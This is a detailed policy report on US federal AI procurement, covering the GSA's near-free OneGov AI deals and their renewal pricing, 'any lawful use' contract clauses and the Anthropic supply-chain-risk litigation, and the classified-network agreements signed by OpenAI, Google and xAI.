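The Pentagon committed about $2 million to each of its four developers at signing, while civilian agencies could start with a dollar. From August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a series of agreements under its OneGov purchasing programme that gave agencies access to AI for a year or more at almost no charge. Ordinary discounts have since replaced the best-known of those offers. The government has also begun to use its purchasing rules to influence how models answer and what a supplier may refuse to do.

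### The offers

OpenAI made the first offer, which GSA (2025) announced on 6 August 2025. Executive branch agencies could each get ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for all their users for $1 for a year. The offer included 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models. Agencies had previously paid $191 per user per year, according to Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

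Six days later GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents, and xAI, Microsoft and Perplexity made similar offers. The prices and end dates below come from GSA's *OneGov IT*, the programme's public list of discounts, as of August 2026.

| Product | Introductory price | Listed end date | What followed |
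|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | Half-price usage until the end of 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per agency, later listed as $1 per user | 30 September 2026 | One-month extension, then 40% off usage |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | 30 September 2026 | Same price, extended twice, to 28 February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | 14 March 2027 | Not yet expired |
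| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | 31 March 2027 | Not yet expired |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Free for the first year | Varies | Multi-year discount on Copilot and Microsoft 365 together |

The public list gives only an outline of each deal. The latest details are in a discount sheet that only logged-in government users can open.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for these AI products, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. People with access do not necessarily use the products. OpenAI reports just over a million government users, including state and local staff.

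GSA credits the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, or about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it says now have access. GSA does not explain the calculation in its announcement. If it compared the offers with normal prices, the total includes a lot of money that agencies would never have spent.

### How the first year ended

In August 2026, a month before three of the offers were due to lapse, there was still no public plan for replacing them. According to the reseller Carahsoft's Gemini page, customers had to renew "at a per user price". Its ChatGPT page described price tiers based on the number of users, and its Claude page gave only the deadline.

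OpenAI and GSA announced their replacement deal on 10 September, less than three weeks before the old one was due to end. It runs from October 2026 to December 2028. OpenAI waives its usual fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). State, local and tribal governments can get the same terms.

After President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA removed Claude from its catalogue in early 2026, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) noted. Claude was back on the OneGov list by August. Anthropic kept the $1 offer going through October and then agreed to a 40% discount with no minimum spend. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that use across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year, but does not give the starting figure. Google has so far kept its introductory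 price. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google's second extension came two days after the first ran out.

Under their new deals, OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. An agency therefore pays nothing for unused accounts. But analysts quoted by Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, pointed out that its bill is harder to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of it. GSA describes OpenAI's new pricing as "stable", but the announced discount is a percentage, so agencies will pay more if OpenAI raises its commercial prices, unless the contract contains a cap that neither side has mentioned.

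### What a cheap year can cost later

An example with invented figures shows why a developer might give its product away. An agency has 10,000 users, and when its near-free year ends it pays $30 per user per month, or $3.6 million a year. A rival offers an equally good product for 20% less, a saving of $720,000 a year. But switching would cost the agency $2 million to retrain staff, move their files and saved projects, rebuild the software connected to the old model and repeat its security checks. Recovering that money would take almost three years. Over a 27-month contract, the length of OpenAI's new deal, the agency would save only $1.62 million, less than the cost of switching.

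The agency may therefore be right to stay with the more expensive product, and its supplier can take advantage of that. If the agency plans three years ahead, the supplier can charge about $5.50 more per user per month than the rival before switching makes sense.

Lower prices don't remove the problem. At ChatGPT's old price of $191 a year, the bill would be $1.9 million. A 20% discount would save $382,000 a year, so the agency would need more than five years to recover the $2 million switching cost. The switching cost matters most. If staff only type questions into a chat window, it might be $200,000, which the agency in the original example would recover in under four months.

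Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law specialist who criticised "regulation by contract" at the Pentagon, thinks habit will be the main obstacle to switching products. She told a webinar that the OneGov deals may not technically tie agencies to one product, but that people rarely move once they have set up their work in a tool. She said she "would weep" if she had to delete the Claude account that holds her projects. In a research paper on OneGov, she warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal" and said they should secure good terms while the developers are still competing for their business.

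When the health department cut off Claude in early 2026, an employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, said the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. This was one person's estimate, and a sudden ban does more damage than a planned move. The 18 months also began well before the $1 offer. An agency can become dependent on a model at any price, although a near-free one will presumably attract more users sooner.

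Under federal purchasing rules, officials must guard against one version of this tactic, known as "buying-in", in which a supplier bids below cost and expects to recover the loss later, for instance through follow-on contracts at inflated prices. The OneGov deals are hard to describe this way on present evidence, since OpenAI and Anthropic both followed their $1 offers with large discounts from their commercial prices. However, those discounts expire too, and agencies will probably depend on the products more by then.

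Ask Sage, a smaller company that helps organisations use AI models, objected almost immediately, filing protests with GAO against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals in August 2025. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complained that agencies did not know what they would pay after the first year. He also said that the $1 price covered only the chat interface, and that agencies would pay regular fees for secure versions of the models, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Another of his complaints was that the products lacked FedRAMP security approval. Chaillan had a commercial interest in the outcome, but events supported two of his points. Agencies learned OpenAI's second-year price only weeks before they had to pay it, and OpenAI did not obtain FedRAMP approval until eight months after its offer began.

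### The case for cheap trials

Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing service, defended the deals by saying that agencies wanted to try the technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". This is a serious argument, because an ordinary award can take two years, and an agency that has never used a chatbot at scale can only guess how many licences it needs or which tasks the product does well. After a year of cheap use, it has its own records to negotiate with. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected the companies to use those records to justify their prices at renewal.

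Cheap official tools may also keep staff from using unofficial ones. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved.

Agencies could also accept several offers at once. The health department gave its staff ChatGPT and, a couple of months later, Claude, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. An agency with several products can compare them on its own work and fall back on another if it loses one. This probably weakens lock-in more than any contract term, but it does little for a small company that cannot afford to give its product away.

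GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in and points out that agencies must still follow the usual competition rules when they place an order. Under those rules, though, an agency can normally place a $1 order with any supplier in the catalogue without comparing offers. By the time the bill is large enough to require a real competition, one of the bidders may already have thousands of users inside the agency.

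The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had anticipated some of this in memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, which advises agencies on avoiding lock-in. Under the memo, contracts should let agencies move data and models elsewhere, and should provide for clear licences, transparent pricing and the supplier's help in passing on knowledge. The memo also bars suppliers from training commercially available models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent.

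In the example, such terms would make it easier to move files and rebuild software, but not to change people's habits. They also came slightly too late for the first offers, because M-25-22 covers purchases that agencies opened to bids from about October 2025, and GSA had announced the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deals that August.

### From the "woke AI" order to a contract clause

In July 2025, two weeks before the first $1 offer, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from deliberately building partisan judgments into its answers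 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Few people would object to the first principle. The second is harder to apply, because people disagree about which answers are neutral, and the order's examples of ideology all come from one side of American politics. A developer that wants to keep its contracts has a reason to favour answers the current administration considers neutral, even if no official asks it to.

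The order is milder in its details. It directs OMB to allow for technical limits and to give developers some latitude in how they comply. They may comply by disclosing documents such as a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) and evaluation results. OMB's December 2025 memo, M-26-04, follows this approach, and a company can meet most of its requirements by supplying paperwork. The memo requires agencies to put the principles into their contracts for language models and to obtain basic documentation, including the developer's acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad answers.

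GSA went further on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, and published a draft clause for AI contracts in its catalogue. The draft would license the government to use an AI system for "any lawful government purpose" for the length of the contract, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A contractor could not refuse to produce an output or analysis because of its own discretionary policies. The clause would override the developer's commercial licence terms, according to *AI for Government* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It would also cover AI companies whose services support a GSA contractor, including developers that sell only through someone else, according to Jenner & Block (2026).

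This is an "any lawful use" clause for civilian government, so a developer's usage policy would no longer apply where it is stricter than the law. The effect on the model's own refusals is less clear. A model often refuses a request because its developer trained it to follow company policy, and an agency could argue that such a refusal is the company's discretionary policy in another form. The company could point out that the draft would not require it to retrain its model.

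The draft also contained protections for the buyer, including rights to test the systems and switch suppliers. An analysis in Lawfare found the draft closer to a bespoke defence contract than to the usual terms for commercial products. The government has good reasons for some of these terms. An elected government can fairly object when a supplier's private policy stops a tax office from doing something Congress has authorised. But the law has few specific rules for many new uses of AI, so "lawful" uses can include many that no legislature has considered.

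GSA revised the clause after industry complaints, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected to parts of it in August, including the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). OpenAI's new agreement includes "GSA's AI terms and conditions". GSA's announcement describes these as a way to protect government data, and does not mention lawful use or refusals.

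### Government versions and everyone's models

A developer can satisfy a condition on outputs by changing the system prompt for its government customers, without altering the public's version. It can also change the model's training, but that would probably affect everyone, because civilian agencies mostly use the same models as private companies. ChatGPT Enterprise is a commercial product, and Anthropic advertises Claude for Government as having "near-feature parity with commercial offerings". Anthropic did build separate models for military and intelligence customers, but building one for every civilian agency that objects to an answer would be expensive.

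As written, the rules give developers little reason to retrain and should have little effect on public models, because the order accepts disclosure and GSA's March draft did not ask for retraining. The incentive could still affect training informally, since a company with a single main model may find it simplest to train that model to avoid offending any large customer.

There is little direct evidence either way. In the autumn of 2025, a few months after the order, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in their public models. But both companies had been working on the problem before the order, and they have commercial reasons to avoid annoying users on either side of politics. A better test would be to ask the government and public versions of a model the same political questions before and after a contract took effect. Outside researchers can question the public versions,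 but they would need an agency's help to question the government ones.

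## Anthropic's refusal, its exclusion and the two court rulings

Before GSA published its draft clause for civilian AI contracts in March 2026, the Pentagon had demanded similar terms from Anthropic. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws, winning the first case in August and losing the second in September. The judges disagreed about whether the government had acted against Anthropic because of the company's contract terms or its public criticism.

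### What the limits on Claude Gov could do

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not dispute that Anthropic could neither see nor block a breach of its usage policy.

The Pentagon also decided which version of Claude to run. Whenever Anthropic supplied a new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested it on prompts that imitated real tasks before approving it. Anthropic only answered their questions and requests. Until March 2026 the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from the company.

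Anthropic also builds limits into the model itself, as the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit stressed in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The company trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a set of general principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The appeals court noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. One known case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial version of Claude.

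Both courts described Anthropic's limits accurately. The district court focused on the contract, while the appeals court focused on the model, whose behaviour Anthropic shapes before delivery.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss putting Claude on the military's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

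On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". An exception for Anthropic would now have gone against the department's written policy.

From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records about citizens that it never had the staff to read. A model could read them all and compile a profile of each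 person.

Amodei objected that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were right and launch the strike by itself. A better model might overcome this objection, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

Amodei wrote in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon on how to run operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But the company also made a moral argument, telling the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

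The government says Anthropic wanted more than two prohibitions. According to Michael, the company's leaders told officials at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that they would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. She may well be right about what Anthropic intended, but an officer during an operation might see little difference between a company that grants exceptions by phone and one that holds a veto.

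Officials were also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), news reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Michael never identified anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

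### Two threats in one meeting

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that its models were unsafe or insecure. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

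These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is essential. An official could reply that a product can be vital even if its supplier is unreliable, just as a munitions factory can be vital even if its owner might close it. But the government later told Judge Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly tamper with new versions of the model. Forcing the company to keep supplying those versions would not reduce that risk and would give the company a grievance.

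On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The orders of 27 February and how far they reached

The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

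The justification came after the announcement. Michael dated his four-page memo 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The company did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, according to the brief Anthropic (2026) filed in the appeals court.

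Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic went much further than ending a contract. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude in software it sells to the Air Force, in designing civilian airliners and in its payroll department. If the Pentagon stops buying from Anthropic, the aircraft maker can carry on as before. If the Pentagon excludes Anthropic from its supply chain, the aircraft maker must take Claude out of the Air Force software. Under Hegseth's post, it would have had to stop using Claude altogether or give up its military business. The ban also covered sales to Anthropic, so a cloud company with a Pentagon contract could not have rented computers to Anthropic.

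Judge Lin called this a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on a company through the companies that deal with it. The government's lawyers admitted that no statute authorised it and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. But he had not withdrawn the order, and the lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving future contracts to companies that complied.

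Before any court intervened, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the orders, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. Lin blocked the orders on 26 March, so no one can check that estimate against events. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

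### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes for the designation. Section 3252 of Title 10, passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons. Section 4713 of Title 41, passed in 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. Only the D.C. Circuit can review the use of Section 4713, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

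The definitions of a supply chain risk look similar but differ at important points.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Government actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 exclusion |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
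| Hostile motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | The designation and Hegseth's ban fall, and agencies may not carry out Trump's order | The exclusion stands |

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, a plaintiff must show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

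Lin's best evidence was Michael's memo. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, then when it asked for an approval role, and again when it began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his post, Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin also noted that the Pentagon had accepted stricter limits for two years without raising any security concern, so the limits alone were unlikely to explain the sudden alarm.

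She found another problem in the government's argument. Its lawyers said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. She reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing, so its refusal to sign could not fully explain the designation. Her argument is good but not conclusive, since the Pentagon could answer that it began to suspect the company because of the refusal.

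On due process, Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a security risk and barring it from federal work. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which found that the Pentagon should have given another company, Hesai, a chance to respond before putting it on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection. She also thought earlier notice would have helped the Pentagon, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's belief that the company could access a military system in use.

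Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote that law to address covert acts such as hiding malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could no longer trust the company. Lin wrote that if distrust were enough, the limits on the secretary's power would mean nothing.

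The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he discussed none in the six identical letters he sent to committees. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

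Lin concluded that the designation was arbitrary and that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risks of updates. Meanwhile, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

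When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, its lawyer would not say yes or no.

Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favour of some agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means.

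### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic were enough reason to see a risk, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. In June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and upheld it.

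Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. The majority took "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, a developer manipulates its model by training a restriction into it, and denies the customer a function when the model refuses a task. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

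The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it has no "kill switch". It reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic shapes each of them through training. Katsas wrote that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

The argument is stronger than Michael's original warning about a mid-operation shutdown, because training is a real form of control. But it applies to every developer that trains its own models. The Pentagon also tests new versions before it uses them and can keep the old one if it finds a problem. Testing would probably catch a model that openly refused certain tasks, but might miss a subtle change that affected only rare situations.

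Differences in wording between the two laws support the majority's reading. Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older law has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where the older law has "subvert". Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. Both courts could therefore be right, at least about what the statutes mean.

### The dissent

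Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had misread the 2018 law. "Manipulate" appears at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read it as covering the same sort of conduct, namely subversive acts that someone carries out by deception. She did not think the law reached a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. Since this was enough to decide the case for Anthropic, she did not rule on its free speech claim. (The Clearinghouse's summary has Henderson arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the opposite of what she wrote.)

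Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, similarly complains that the majority treats ordinary, openly stated licence terms as a hostile act. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

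Under the majority's reading, the secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. These safeguards are weak if judges defer heavily to him on both points. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude, a standard that would allow the exclusion of nearly any supplier that is hard to remove.

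### Where the courts really conflict

The free speech findings are much harder to reconcile than the readings of the statutes. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but found no causal link between them. He pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon still gave it an agreement in July 2025. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon acted only when those negotiations broke down. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this reasoning at length.

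Timing does not settle whether the government excluded Anthropic for its refusal or for its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the company's final refusal and its most prominent criticism of the Pentagon's position. Lin and Katsas could each cite that day, but they placed the burden of proof on different parties. Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

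The rulings conflict partly because the courts reviewed different measures. Anthropic's refusal to sign plausibly explains why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems. It is a much weaker explanation for why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why an aircraft maker could not use it for payroll. Lin reviewed those wider measures, which were not before the D.C. Circuit. But she also found the narrower designation retaliatory, and on that point one of the courts must be wrong.

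The two rulings also differed over notice. The D.C. Circuit held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to notify Anthropic after the exclusion instead of before. It added that any mistake was harmless, because the company later received the supporting documents, responded and lost. Lin had rejected the same claim of urgency under the older law. The claim seems doubtful, since the department had just spent three months negotiating and planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

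### Operational risk, and the freedom to buy elsewhere

The government's best argument holds even if Anthropic is not hostile. A commander needs to know before an operation what a tool will do and whether anyone might object to its use. It is not always clear what terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous" cover. For example, a missile defence system may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. If the supplier sets limits on use, someone has to interpret them, and a disagreement could arise at a critical moment. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to this "operational uncertainty". He argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier on which a mission depends is in a different position.

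The best reply is that a buyer who dislikes a supplier's conditions can choose another supplier. Hegseth said he had many to choose from, Amodei offered to help with the move, and rivals were willing to accept "any lawful use" terms. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, contrasts the "rarely used" 2018 statute with the ordinary procurement channels the Pentagon could have used to wind down the relationship. Those channels would have removed the operational risk without declaring the company a threat to national security.

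The reply is less convincing when Claude is built into other companies' products. Cancelling Anthropic's own agreement would have left Claude inside those products, and the Pentagon might not have known where. This is the strongest justification for the exclusion, but the government developed it late, since Michael did not give subcontractors as a reason in his memo. Lin also thought ordinary purchasing rules offered ways to deal with subcontractors. For instance, the Pentagon could have told its contractors not to use Claude in their work for the department.

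Operational risk is therefore a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, and a reasonable one for removing it from military products. It does not justify a ban on unrelated business or on use by civilian agencies.

Anthropic received unusually broad support. In the D.C. Circuit, 15 friend-of-the-court briefs backed the company and one, from Thayer, backed the government, though the count is weak evidence of who was right on the law. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products that contained Claude. They feared the government could treat them the same way without any findings or process. A group of 38 people who work in AI warned that the orders would discourage experts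 from openly debating the technology's risks.

### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Pentagon unlawfully failed to give advance notice. It also cites the conflict with Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

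The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but Henderson's dissent and the disagreement with Lin give the judges further reasons to reconsider the case.

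In the California case, the government had asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to overturn Lin's March injunction. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin refused to suspend her August order for even seven days, noting that the government had complied with the earlier injunction for five months without identifying any harm. WIRED expects years of appeals over both rulings.

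Both rulings apply until a higher court intervenes. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work that contractors do for it. Those contractors can still use Claude in their other work, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

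## The classified agreements that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused, and between February and April 2026 each agreed to put its models on classified networks. Their deals differed. OpenAI says it kept limits on surveillance and weapons, along with the technical means to enforce them. Google accepted wording that lawyers consider unenforceable, and almost nothing is public about xAI's terms.

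### Who agreed to what, and when

xAI was first. By 23 February it had signed an agreement to put its model, Grok, on classified systems for "all lawful use", according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). A defence official confirmed the deal, but xAI did not comment, and no clause of the agreement has become public. When the Pentagon listed its classified suppliers in May, it named SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, instead of xAI.

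A source told Axios that OpenAI was still "not close to getting a deal" on 23 February. OpenAI reached one four days later, within hours of Hegseth announcing that he was excluding Anthropic. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman recounts in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". After widespread criticism, Altman went back to the Pentagon, and on 2 March OpenAI published stronger wording on surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on this wording but not yet formally signed it.

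Google signed its agreement on 27 April. It amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon API access to its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google has not published the text. The known wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, and other outlets have repeated it, including The Decoder in *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

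On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and five other companies for "lawful operational use" on networks at impact levels 6 and 7 (War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Some of the eight were still finalising their contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), and the Pentagon did not disclose start dates or payments.

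| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 February, new wording on 2 March | 27 April | By 23 February |
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | Not public |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Not public |
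| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request | Not public |
| Where the terms come from | OpenAI's own post and a redacted release | Press reports of the contract | A defence official |

### Three texts of OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's post of 28 February quotes several clauses that allow use for "all lawful purposes" and rule out, among other things, "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". A stricter clause added in March bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon accepts that the ban covers tracking them with personal data it has bought.

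The government released a different text, the 27 February amendment, to The Intercept with the "System Oversight" section blacked out. Biddle's account of the release quotes none of the clauses that OpenAI published, so it neither confirms nor contradicts them.

The Intercept found the phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the released copy of P00003, an earlier amendment, where it describes the models OpenAI was to supply. The phrase does not appear in the clauses OpenAI published. The signatures are on a separate form dated 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to an amendment called P00003, but not whether the released copy is the version it agreed to.

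If the final agreement includes the phrase "minimal refusal rates", it was a requirement, though a vague one, since "minimal" is not a number and the parties could argue about whether OpenAI had met it. OpenAI says it struck the phrase out, and the evidence so far shows only that the Pentagon wanted it.

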